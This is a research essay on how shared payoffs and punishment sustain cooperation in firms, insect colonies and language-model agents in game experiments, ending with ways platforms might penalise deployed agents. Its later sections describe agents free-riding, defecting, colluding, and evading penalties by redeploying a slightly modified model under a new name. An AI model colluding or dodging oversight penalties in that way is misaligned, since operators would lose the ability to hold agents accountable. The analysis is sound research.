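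Inadequate controls could result from neighbours' reluctance to confront each other, so the explanations are compatible. But with only a few countries to compare, we can't tell from history how much of the failure was due to closeness. A better test would compare Irish cooperatives with similar competition and funding that differed in how close their members were.

### Firms that own shares in their rivals

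Ownership gives a more exact measure of shared payoffs. Suppose each of two firms holds a fraction v of the other's shares, with no say in how it is run. Each firm's value is then its own profit plus v times the other's value, or

V₁ = (π₁ + vπ₂) / (1 − v²).

A firm that maximises its value therefore gives its rival's profit a weight of v relative to its own. The sharing weight is α = v/(1 + v), so a holding of 25% gives α = 0.2. Cooperation here means collusion to keep prices high, which benefits the firms and harms their customers.

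Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006), in *Partial Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion*, assume that firms sell identical products and compete on price. Take two firms that split a monopoly profit of 1 per period. A firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole market, but loses its share of what the rival would have earned. In the price war that follows, both firms charge what the product costs them and earn nothing. Leaving out the common factor 1/(1 − v²), the temptation is (1 − v)/2 and the loss from the price war is (1 + v)/2 per period. The minimum δ is therefore

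δ = (1 − v) / 2.

Cross-holdings reduce the temptation to undercut without softening the price war that follows, because each firm still gains by undercutting any price above cost. Gilo and colleagues prove that, in their model, a larger stake in a rival never makes collusion harder, but it may not make it easier. If only one of two identical firms owns part of the other, the firm without a stake still needs a δ of at least 1/2 to collude. With more firms, collusion depends on the "maverick", the firm with the strongest incentive to undercut. A larger stake helps only if every firm already holds a stake in some rival, the maverick has a direct or indirect interest in the firm buying the shares, and the shares are not the maverick's own.

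In *Collusive Behavior and Partial Ownership of Rivals*, Malueg (1992) models two firms that each choose how much to produce. If collusion breaks down, both produce more, but a firm that owns part of its rival raises output by less because the extra output would reduce the value of its stake. Cross-holdings therefore weaken both the temptation to cheat and the punishment for cheating, and Malueg showed that collusion can become harder to sustain as a result.

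The outcome depends on how price responds to output. If production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus total output, the temptation is (1 − v)²/64 and the loss from reversion is (1 + v)(1 − v)²/(8(3 + v)²), again without the common factor. Both shrink like (1 − v)² as v approaches 1, as in Nakao's model of gifts. The table compares this case with one in which price falls exponentially with output.

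| Share each firm holds in the other | Minimum δ, price competition | Minimum δ, quantities, linear demand | Minimum δ, quantities, exponential demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

When firms compete on quantity, cross-holdings have little effect in either direction. They have a large effect under price competition because the price war is equally severe however much of each other the firms own.

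Cross-holdings raise prices even if firms never collude, because each firm wants to protect its investment. In the example with linear demand, the price without collusion rises from 0.33 to 0.38 when each firm buys 25% of the other. Empirical work therefore needs more than high prices to show that a threat of punishment is sustaining collusion.

*Collusive Conduct in Duopolies* (Parker and Röller, 1997) examined the early American mobile telephone industry, in which regulators licensed two firms in each local market. Prices were less competitive where the two firms had ownership links or also competed in other markets. *The Product Market Impact of Minority Stake Acquisitions* (Nain and Wang, 2018) found that prices and profit margins in American manufacturing rose after firms bought minority stakes in rivals. Both findings are consistent with either explanation. Firms may also prefer to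 invest in rivals whose prices they expect to rise anyway.

Heim and colleagues (2022) come closer to testing the link with collusion in *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions*. They found that purchases of minority stakes in rivals rose sharply after countries introduced leniency programmes, which spare a cartel member from punishment if it confesses first and so make betrayal more attractive. This suggests that firms were trying to stabilise their cartels, though some may have given up on collusion and bought stakes to soften competition without it.

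Researchers also dispute whether investment funds that own shares in several competitors weaken competition between them. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* that such holdings had raised US air fares by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the evidence and attributed the correlation to airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than to who owned the airlines. Even if the first estimate is right, it measures the effect of softer competition rather than of the threat of a price war.

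In 2025 the European Commission fined two food-delivery companies, Delivery Hero and Glovo, €329 million for agreeing not to poach each other's staff, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up national markets. It found that the minority stake Delivery Hero then held in Glovo had helped them collude. Gilo and colleagues' model wouldn't predict easier collusion from a one-way stake, because it doesn't reduce the other firm's temptation to cheat. But a stake may also let the shareholder learn what its rival is doing and influence its decisions, which makes cheating easier to detect.

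### Relatedness as a sharing weight

Biologists have their own version of the sharing weight. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative if

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper's reproduction, b is the benefit to the relative's, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings in humans r is 1/2, which corresponds to an α of 1/3. Relatives therefore behave as if they partly shared each other's payoffs, whether or not they feel any affection.

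Alger and Weibull (2009), in *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution*, show that Hamilton's rule can overstate altruism when relatives respond to each other. In their model, two siblings decide how hard to work and then share what they produce. A less altruistic sibling works less, knowing that the other will help out if things go badly. This gives selfishness an extra advantage, so evolution sustains a degree of altruism below the 1/2 that the rule predicts for siblings, and lower still in harsh environments.

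Altruism affects the siblings' effort in two ways. Each can rely more on the other, but each also wants to have something to give. The first effect dominates at intermediate levels of altruism, and the second when altruism is strong. Alger and Weibull cite evidence of both in human families. People in Mali who received money from relatives worked less, while households in seventeenth-century Slavonia reduced their risk by growing a wider range of crops when their extended family had more grain. These findings show that closer interests can raise or lower effort even without the threat of punishment.

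### Workers that eat each other's eggs

In many species of bees, wasps and ants, workers can't mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is related to her own son by 1/2 and to the queen's son, her brother, by only 1/4. She therefore gains by replacing one of the queen's sons with her own. Other workers can stop her by eating her eggs, which biologists call policing.

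Whether they gain by doing so depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If she has mated equally with k males, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

1/8 + 1/(4k).

| Males the queen has mated with | Relatedness to own son | To the queen's son | To another worker's son | Gain from replacing another worker's son with the queen's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
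| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A worker gains the same from replacing a queen's son with her own, however many males the queen has mated with. But the more closely related workers are, the less reason they have to stop each other from laying eggs. If this policing has no other benefit, selection favors it only when the queen has mated with more than two males. Honeybee queens typically mate with ten or more, and honeybee workers destroy nearly all worker-laid eggs.

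Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced Altruism in Insect Societies*, compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were less closely related, because policing was more effective in those species. We would expect the opposite if relatedness were the main reason workers refrain from laying. In colonies that had lost their queen, and with her the policing, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related. Relatedness therefore seems to reduce selfishness, but effective policing reduces it more.

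The comparison covered only ten species, most of them wasps with a common ancestry, so other differences between species could account for part of the pattern. Policing may also have evolved because egg-laying workers do less work, in which case it would be useful at any degree of relatedness. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species and found that relatedness did not explain how many males were workers' sons. Wenseleers and Ratnieks found support for an effect of relatedness in a larger comparison, also published in 2006.

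Comparing colonies of the same species removes many of these differences, but not all. Foster and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that Saxon wasps policed each other only in colonies where the queen had mated with several males. In 2011, Bonckaert and colleagues found that the colony's stage of development explained the pattern better than the number of males the queen had mated with.

Frank (1995), in *Mutual Policing and Repression of Competition in the Evolution of Cooperative Groups*, modelled when policing should evolve. Group members compete over a common resource with intensity z, and competition destroys part of it. Policing at level a ensures that a fraction a of the resource is divided fairly, and costs each member c times its own contribution to policing. A member's reproductive success is

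[a − c·a_own + (1 − a) × z_own/z] × [1 − (1 − a)z],

where a and z are group averages. Without policing, competition settles at z = 1 − r, so the group achieves only a fraction r of its potential. Policing can spread if

r < 1 − c.

Suppose full policing uses up 10% of the group's potential. At a relatedness of 0.5, a group achieves 50% of its potential without policing and 90% with full policing. Once relatedness exceeds 0.9, policing no longer evolves, but restraint alone then achieves more than 90%. In this model, closely related members stop policing exactly when it would use up more than it saves. Povey's islanders, by contrast, can lose a useful threat while some temptation remains, though the loss is small when payoffs are nearly shared.

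An insect that eats an egg also directly removes the gain from cheating, so the insects don't need to be patient or remember past behaviour. The egg is food, so the insect that eats it loses little by punishing.

### How often people pay to punish

People may also usually punish at little sacrifice to themselves. In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, Guala (2012) accepted that many people pay to punish free riders in the laboratory, but argued that there is little evidence that individuals do so in everyday life. In the small societies that anthropologists have described, people gossip, ridicule, avoid offenders or act together, all of which spread or reduce the burden of punishing. Experiments in which people can pay to punish may reveal a motive without showing what sustains cooperation outside the laboratory.

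Gintis and Fehr replied that coordinated punishment still depends on individuals willing to take part. They added that costly punishment may be rare because people expect it and so behave. This is a fair point, but it makes the claim hard to test by counting punishments, since punishments will be rare both where threats work and where nobody makes them.

Later fieldwork supports parts of both positions. In *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) found that the Turkana of East Africa beat or fined men who deserted or showed cowardice on cattle raids. The punishment was severe, but the community decided on it and carried it out together. In *Direct and Indirect Punishment among Strangers in the Field*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014) staged littering at a German railway station. Bystanders who could punish the litterer by withholding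 help tended to do so instead of confronting them.

The borrowers in Peru and Guatemala also relied on visits, loss of reputation and expulsion. This is encouraging for partners with closely shared payoffs, because such sanctions require little of the punisher and destroy little that both partners value.

### When sharing is not assigned at random

A correlation between closeness and cooperation could arise because closeness changes behaviour, because successful partners become close, or because a third factor affects both. The direction of the bias is often unclear. Borrowers who expect trouble may turn to relatives, which would make family ties look harmful, but they may also exclude relatives they know to be unreliable, which would make the ties look useful.

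Chance assignment, as in Ayacucho, addresses the bias that arises when people choose their own partners. It doesn't separate the effects of a tie, because living nearby can increase sympathy, improve information and make a loss of reputation more painful at the same time. None of the field studies tests whether sympathy weakens threats, which would require varying sympathy while holding information and the available sanctions constant, then observing how partners respond to a known offence.

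Families, firms and insect colonies seldom have payoffs that nearly coincide. A cross-holding of 25% gives an α of 0.2, human siblings have an α of 1/3, and full sister bees, whose relatedness is 3/4, have an α of about 0.43. The field evidence is therefore most informative about intermediate sharing.

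## Experiments with AI agents

Experimenters can set the payoffs of AI agents exactly, so they could test partners whose interests are as close as they like. Few have done so. Most of the experiments that look relevant use copies of one AI model, which need not share payoffs. If one copy haggles for a buyer and another for a seller, one gains what the other loses, even though both run on the same weights (the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour). Two unrelated models have identical payoffs if they earn a single joint reward. Sharing weights may make a partner easier to predict, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat as sharing payoffs does.

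### Mixing rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses them) towards whatever brought more reward. The reward serves as the agent's payoff, so designers can share payoffs by mixing rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a simple way to do it. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it learns to maximise

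s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others.

With two agents, 1 − s is the sharing weight α. At s = 1/n, every agent maximises the group's total.

In a public goods game where each unit in the pot returns k to every player, contributing a unit lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 − k and raises each other player's by k. The agent's mixed reward therefore changes by −s(1 − k) + (1 − s)k = k − s. Agents that keep a share s ≤ k of their own reward have no incentive to withhold contributions, even without a threat of punishment.

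Learning agents can still miss an outcome that would benefit them all. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test games for such agents, reports results for several mixes of individual and common reward. In its prisoner's dilemma, agents earned an average of 144 when they kept their own rewards, 260 at a mixing ratio of 0.5 and 227 with a fully common reward. Results varied enough between runs that the drop from 260 to 227 may be noise, but agents in another game, Clean Up, also did best at 0.5. A fully common reward removes the temptation to cheat, but it can also make good behaviour harder to learn, probably because an agent can't easily tell whether its own action or another agent's produced the result. In a third game, Gift Refinement, earnings fell sharply whenever the reward was less than fully common.

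*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents on a grid that all learn one policy but receive separate rewards. Each agent's reward is its average payoff from prisoner's dilemmas with its four neighbours. An agent that defects on a cooperator still gains as much as it would if every agent had its own policy.

### Adding a punishment

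The easiest way to let learning agents punish is to give them an extra action that reduces both their own reward and a target's. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, found that standard learning algorithms often fail to use this action well. A punisher loses reward immediately and benefits only if its target later learns to behave better, which is hard for an algorithm to discover by trial and error.

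Earlier researchers tried to avoid this problem by giving agents a bonus for punishing. Tang and colleagues tested one such method, from 2022, in a coin-collecting game. Both agents ended up punishing every action to earn the bonus and never learned to collect the coins.

In their own method, a formula decides when to punish, rather than the agent's policy. Each agent has a second network that learns which of a partner's possible actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. If the partner takes an action that this network rates as more harmful than average, the agent imposes a penalty proportional to the rating. The agent punishes less often if earlier penalties have failed to reduce the partner's cheating. The penalties and their costs count towards the agents' rewards.

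Tang and colleagues tried a range of penalties and costs in a repeated public goods game with five agents. Each agent could contribute 1 unit, and the group tripled the pot and shared it equally. So k was 0.6 and the temptation to keep the unit was 0.4. With four others punishing, a penalty of just over 0.1 from each should be enough to deter cheating. In training, the agents needed more:

| Penalty imposed by each punisher | Cost to the punisher | Result |
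|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | Full cooperation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.4 | Cooperation fails |
| 0.3 or more | 0 to 1.4 | Full cooperation |

Punishers lose 1.4 to impose a penalty of 0.3, almost five times as much as they take away. Selfish agents would rarely punish on those terms if they were free to choose. The experiment therefore measures how severe a punishment has to be when someone is certain to carry it out, but doesn't test whether the agents would choose to punish.

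Punishing the right agent matters a great deal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained rating network with a random one, the group's reward fell to almost nothing, from 24.6 in the coin game and from 19.0 in a stag hunt game.

The coin game also allows a comparison between punishment and shared rewards. Each of two agents gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is its partner's colour, the partner loses 2. With a gain G of 1 and a harm H of 2, the formula G/(G + H) implies that the temptation to steal disappears at a sharing weight of 1/3. Agents trained with D3C, a method that mixes rewards, learned to leave each other's coins alone, but more slowly than agents using adaptive punishment. In a foraging game with twelve agents, the D3C agents did worse than agents that learned independently.

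Another method is more relevant to the question of willingness. It trained one network to act and another to choose whom to punish, both to maximise the group's total reward. The agents kept stealing coins, although each theft lowered the total by 1. A perfect maximiser of that total would have had no reason to steal, so the failure was in what the agents had learned. Tang and colleagues gave each agent its own networks and, in their own method, its own reward, so their main results do not concern shared payoffs or shared weights.

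### A model trained on collective reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in teams. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, who exchange messages and files while they work on tasks such as building software or analysing investments. All the agents use the same weights. After each task, training makes all the agents' actions more or less likely according to how well the whole team performed, without estimating each agent's contribution. The agents' payoffs are therefore fully shared during training.

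Zarov and colleagues then tested the model at various points in training on games it had not trained on. One was a public goods game, in which each agent can keep its own endowment. Without punishment, average contributions were 49% of the endowment at training step 50, rose to 81% at step 100 and fell to 31% at step 150. They recovered to between 50% and 53% by steps 186 to 200. The agents always contributed generously at first, but from step 150 onwards their contributions declined as the game went on. Nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs from step 150 onwards, compared with 23% at step 100.

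With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout the training.

An agent trying to maximise the group's total would contribute everything with or without punishment, since a unit in the pot is worth more to the group than a unit kept. The training had rewarded that aim, but the model did not reliably pursue it in a new game. Contributions were no higher at the end of training than near the beginning. Most of the collective training also can't explain the high contributions under punishment, because the model already gave that much at step 50.

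Averages of 94% or more also leave little cheating to punish. The agents seem to have responded to the threat of punishment from early in the game, whereas people in the London experiment responded only after seeing some punishment. One possible reason is that language models are trained on text about such games, including the famous finding that punishment sustains contributions.

The model showed the same pattern in other games. In a stag hunt with eight agents, each could hunt a hare for a guaranteed 4 tokens or try for a larger payoff that required six of them to hunt a stag. Training on a common reward made the model worse at this coordination problem, in which nobody gains by abandoning a successful hunt. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. Agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but did not mention self-interest more often.

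In a game between two teams of four, the agents spent fewer tokens harming the other team as training went on, but never put more than 1% of their tokens into a pool that benefited all eight agents. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation lasted where something enforced it or where it was rewarded within the game, and declined where it depended on trust.

### Agents that do not respond to punishment

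Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that punishment slightly lowered contributions. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of openly available models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each and k = 0.4. In the punishment condition, an agent could anonymously spend 1 token to take 3 from another. Here too, all four agents in a group ran on the same model, but each had its own payoff.

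The targeting column shows how much the punishment an agent received changed with each extra token it contributed. A positive number means more generous agents received more punishment.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
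| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

In the human experiments that Teo took as his benchmark, punishment raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

Three of the models punished generous agents most, so their punishment would not be expected to encourage generosity, and it didn't. The largest model targeted low contributors. An agent gains 0.6 by keeping a token, and each punishment point reduces its payoff by 3. If the targeting figure counts points, an agent lost about 0.75 on average to punishment for each token it kept, which should have been just enough to make free riding unprofitable. Its agents still contributed no more than they did without punishment, so they must have failed to respond to it.

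When people retaliate against punishment, they can undo its benefits. Teo found almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing in the next, but this may be a result of the experiment's design. The punishers were anonymous, and the punishment prompts that Teo prints list only the current round's contributions, so an agent reading one has no record of having been punished and no way to identify who did it.

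The program counted any reply it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, which also limits what we can learn about how much the agents punished.

### Why the two results differ

The strength of the penalty is unlikely to explain Teo's result. People in London who played with the same endowment, k and three-to-one penalty contributed 15.9 of 20 tokens.

The wording of the prompts looks more important. The contribution prompts that Teo prints explain the pot, the number of rounds and who will see what, but never mention that other players can punish. Punishment could deter an agent only if it inferred the threat from its past earnings, which it couldn't have done in the first round.

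Other work suggests that a single instruction can influence agents more than the rules of the game do. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a game with the same endowment and k, ten periods and a punishment stage. When the experimenters told the agents to maximise their final earnings, contributions were close to zero. Game theory predicts this for selfish players who know when the game will end. By that standard, if the agents in *Avalon-M1* knew how many rounds they would play, their near-total contributions need explaining more than this result does.

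The models also differ in how their contributions change over a game. Without punishment, contributions by the later versions of Avalon-M1 collapsed towards the end, as they do among people, while those by the Qwen models stayed flat or rose. The largest Qwen model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game had a known length of ten rounds. But it mostly gave its usual amount even when told in a prompt that the round was the last. Teo argues that the models retrieve a level of cooperation associated with the type of game and keep to it, rather than working out what to contribute in each round. He notes that a benchmark of newer models found defection in the last round, so this may be a limitation of older or smaller models.

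A model that recalls a standard response could produce either result. The standard response is to contribute if the prompt makes clear that players can punish, and to contribute about half if it describes an ordinary public goods game. I think this is the most plausible explanation for the difference, but nobody has tested it. A direct test would be to tell the Qwen agents about the punishment stage in their prompt. Testing Avalon-M1's base model in the same game would show whether the collective training contributed anything.

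*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave language models the option to punish or reward each other before either of these experiments did. According to its subtitle, reasoning models "become free-riders". More capable models may well be better at recognizing when they can gain by free-riding, but whether they are also better at recognizing the risk of punishment probably depends on how clearly the experimenter describes it.

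### Messages and a more productive pot

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, come closer to varying how much the agents' payoffs are shared. They put four different language models in a ten-round public goods game with punishment and multiplied the pot by either 1.6 or 4. In some groups, each agent could send a one-word message before deciding.

| Pot multiplied by | k | Messages | Contributions | Average payoff |
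|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 | No | 48% | 184 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | Yes | 71% | 128 |
| 4 | 1 | No | 55% | 458 |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 100% | 480 |

At the higher multiplier, k is 1, so an agent gains nothing by keeping a token, and punishment has no cheating to deter. The agents still held back almost half of their tokens until they could send messages. Removing the gain from keeping tokens raised contributions by only 7 percentage points, and the rest of the increase came when each agent could send one word. The shortfall without messages resembles the coordination failures in *SocialJax*, where agents with common rewards also fell short of the best result.

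At the lower multiplier, messages raised contributions but cut payoffs by almost a third. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that other agents exploited and punished those who announced their willingness to cooperate. Alsobay and colleagues found nearly the opposite in people, with punishment helping most in groups that could talk. A one-word message may be too short for agents to agree on who deserves punishment.

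The reported payoffs are somewhat doubtful, because under the rules of the game, ten rounds of full contribution at the higher multiplier should pay 800 rather than 480. The contribution rates are therefore better evidence, particularly for comparing the two multipliers.

The agents' earnings also depended on what they had read beforehand. In a separate part of the study, another model summarised the lessons of earlier, shorter games, and the experimenters added these summaries to the agents' prompts. In the game with punishment, agents with the summaries earned 154 on average, compared with 251 for agents who had played the same earlier games but read only neutral advice. Many agents with the summaries reasoned that betrayal was inevitable because it had been the rational choice in the shorter games.

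### Repetition, mediators and contracts

Players who punish by withdrawing cooperation give up fewer points than players who spend points to fine someone. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared withdrawing cooperation with other ways to sustain it, using six language models in four social dilemmas and a stag hunt. They told every model to maximise its own points. In some matches a model played a copy of itself, but each copy still had its own payoff.

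In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, which corresponds to a δ of 0.8. From the payoffs, we can calculate the minimum δ that grim trigger requires:

| Game | Temptation | Loss per round after cheating | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Public goods, three players | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Trust game (second player) | 10 | 6 | 0.63 |

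The traveller's dilemma is related to the two-part service game. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. Both benefit from high prices, but each wants to undercut the other slightly. In theory, cooperation should be easier to sustain in this game than in the other three. Yet GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often undercut in the first round, so a low minimum δ evidently doesn't help agents that fail to notice they could cooperate. The models as a group did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or because it appeared so often in their training.

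Raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is consistent with the theory, because every value tested was above the 50% that cooperation requires.

The other arrangements were reputation, in which agents meet new partners but can see their past behaviour; mediation, in which agents can let a third party choose for them according to a published rule; and contracts, in which agents agree on payments that depend on what each does. The agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. Tewolde summarises the scores across the four dilemmas in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation. A score of 0 is the payoff from universal defection, and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation.

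| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' own partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. Without any arrangement, selection removed the one model that sometimes cooperated. Selection favoured cooperation when the game was repeated, because models that cheated too readily lost their partners' help.

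Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these arrangements can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, although those that rely on future rounds require players to be patient enough. The differences in the scores must therefore come from how the models use the arrangements. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts and mediators are easier to understand, and warn that the ranking applies to the particular versions they tested. Contracts and mediators also punish automatically, whereas under repetition a player has to decide to punish when the time comes. This advantage would matter more if payoffs were nearly shared. A contract can also transfer money from a cheat to its partner, which is in the partner's interest at any sharing weight below 1/2. The experiment can't show whether the advantage of automatic punishment is real, because none of the models had any stake in another's points beyond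 the game itself. The models also couldn't pay to impose a fine.

### When agents know they are alike

Identical agents may be able to cooperate without shared payoffs or punishment. Suppose I know that my partner will probably make the same choice as I do. If I cheat, my partner has probably cheated too, so I may be better off cooperating.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn this idea into a kind of equilibrium. Let b be the probability that, if I depart from the plan, my partner departs from it in the same way. In a two-player dilemma, cheating gains g if my partner doesn't follow and loses L if it does. Cooperation is an equilibrium in their sense if

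(1 − b)g ≤ bL, that is, b ≥ g/(g + L).

This is the formula for the minimum discount factor under grim trigger, with similarity in place of patience. In the donation game, players who are at least one-third likely to change course together can cooperate even if they meet only once. The loss from defecting comes at the same time as the gain, and neither player has to be willing to punish. If payoffs also converge, the required similarity falls in the same way as the required patience.

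Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound. According to causal decision theory, I should ignore the correlation and defect, because my choice doesn't cause my partner's. Evidential decision theory takes the correlation into account.

Language models differ in whether a partner's similarity leads them to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with separate payoffs. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change coming by 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all at 100%. The samples were small, with ten decisions per setting.

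The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and hardly ever about the group's welfare. Two copies can therefore cooperate without caring about each other, and an observer who saw only their choices might wrongly conclude that they shared payoffs.

Cooperation based on similarity scores seems fragile. How the score was produced made little difference, and some models responded even to random scores. After reading other models' reasoning, they also judged those models to be very similar to themselves. Similarity increased cooperation much less in larger groups. One reason, according to the theory, is that Kundu and colleagues' guarantee is weaker with more players. If b is 0.95 for each pair, the guarantee allows a player to fall short of the best symmetric outcome by at most 5% of the payoff range with two players, but by up to 34% with nine.

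Madmoun and Lahlou found that similar agents cooperated more even when they weren't told they were similar. In a four-player stag hunt without messages, groups of four different models never cooperated, while groups made up of two same-family pairs cooperated 52% of the time. Messages raised these figures to 97% and 100%. Similar models may simply arrive at the same convention more often, which solves a coordination problem but doesn't protect against a temptation to cheat.

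### Varying sharing and punishment together

No experiment with AI agents seems to have varied both the sharing of payoffs and the strength of punishment. Tang and colleagues varied the penalty while each agent kept its own reward. *SocialJax* varied the sharing of rewards. Madmoun and Lahlou compared two values of k, but one of those values removed the temptation to defect.

The rewards in Tang and colleagues' five-player game would be simple to mix, and the theory makes clear predictions for that case. Suppose a punisher can give up 1 unit to take 3 from a cheat. The table shows the penalty each of the four punishers must impose to deter an agent that keeps its unit.

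| Share of own reward kept (s) | Temptation | Penalty needed | Cheat's loss for each unit spent | Punisher's loss for each unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 2.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 2.18 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0 | none | 1.90 | 0.90 |

The necessary penalty falls to zero while punishment is still fairly effective, much as in the donation game. Such a public goods game would therefore not test the hard cases, in which a small temptation to cheat remains until payoffs are almost identical. The experimenter would need a game closer to Povey's bottles, where cheating occasionally brings a large gain and the others lose only slightly more than the cheater gains.

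The agents would also have to choose whether to punish. If a formula imposes the penalties, as in Tang and colleagues' method, sharing rewards can change the temptation to defect and the severity of the penalties, but not the willingness to punish. Running the same game with and without the formula would isolate the effect of sharing on willingness. Povey's model predicts that, near full sharing, agents free to choose would punish too little to deter defection when the temptation is strongest. Agents following the formula would still punish, but deterrence might require larger penalties than the formula allows, because the targets share the punishers' gains and losses.

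## AI agents in use

In laboratory experiments, the experimenters decide whether AI agents can punish each other and how much of its own payoff an agent gives up to do so. Agents in everyday use have no punishment stage. They can penalise another agent only with what their operator (the company or person running them) provides for other purposes, such as messages, shared records and control over their own effort.

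### Means of punishment

An agent could stop working for a colleague that cheats, refuse to deal with it in future, give it a bad rating, report it to the operator, or keep a deposit that it had paid. Each of these depends on arrangements that may not exist:

| Means | What the cheat loses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding work | Help with its own task | The punisher knows who cheated, and the cheat still needs help |
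| Refusing future dealings | A partner | The two would otherwise meet again, and the punisher would recognise the cheat |
| Lowering a reputation score | Work from agents that read the score | A lasting name and a shared record |
| Reporting to an operator | Tools, access or its place in the system | Evidence, and an operator who acts on it |
| Taking a deposit | The deposit | Something the agent values, and somebody to hold it |

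An agent can withhold work without anyone's permission, but this damages a joint result that a nearly aligned agent also values. Refusing to deal with a cheat again also damages that result if the cheat is the best agent for the job. Giving a bad rating or filing a report takes very little effort, so partners with close interests should find these punishments easier to use. Keeping a cheat's deposit may even benefit the punisher, but many agents own nothing to deposit, so an operator would have to let them stake part of their computing budget or their score.

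*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes penalties a platform could impose on an agent that breaks its rules. The platform could lower a learning agent's reward, or take away its tools, shared memory or communication channels. It could also confine the agent to a probationary pool, suspend it or ban it permanently. It could make agents with poor compliance records less likely to be picked for valuable transactions. The paper proposes these penalties against collusion, but they would work equally well against an agent that lets its team down. Because the platform imposes the penalties, a partner's reluctance to punish matters only when the partner decides whether to report the agent.

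### Copies, resets and replacements

A reputation is worth protecting only if the agent can't easily get a new one. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who, after "Model A" is penalized, shifts 1% of its parameters and deploys it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. There is no accepted standard for when a modified agent counts as a new one.

Copying also weakens the deterrent against cheating when the copies keep the same name. If ten copies trade under one name and one cheats, that copy bears only a tenth of the damage to their reputation. It would fully take the other nine tenths into account only if it cared about the other copies as much as itself, so a shared reputation deters cheating best among copies that also share payoffs.

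Resetting an agent erases its memory of who cheated, but a record outside the agent, such as a shared log, survives. Replacing an agent weakens punishment more, because an agent that expects to be shut down at the end of its task has no future dealings to lose. Threats about later jobs can deter it only if it cares what happens to its successor.

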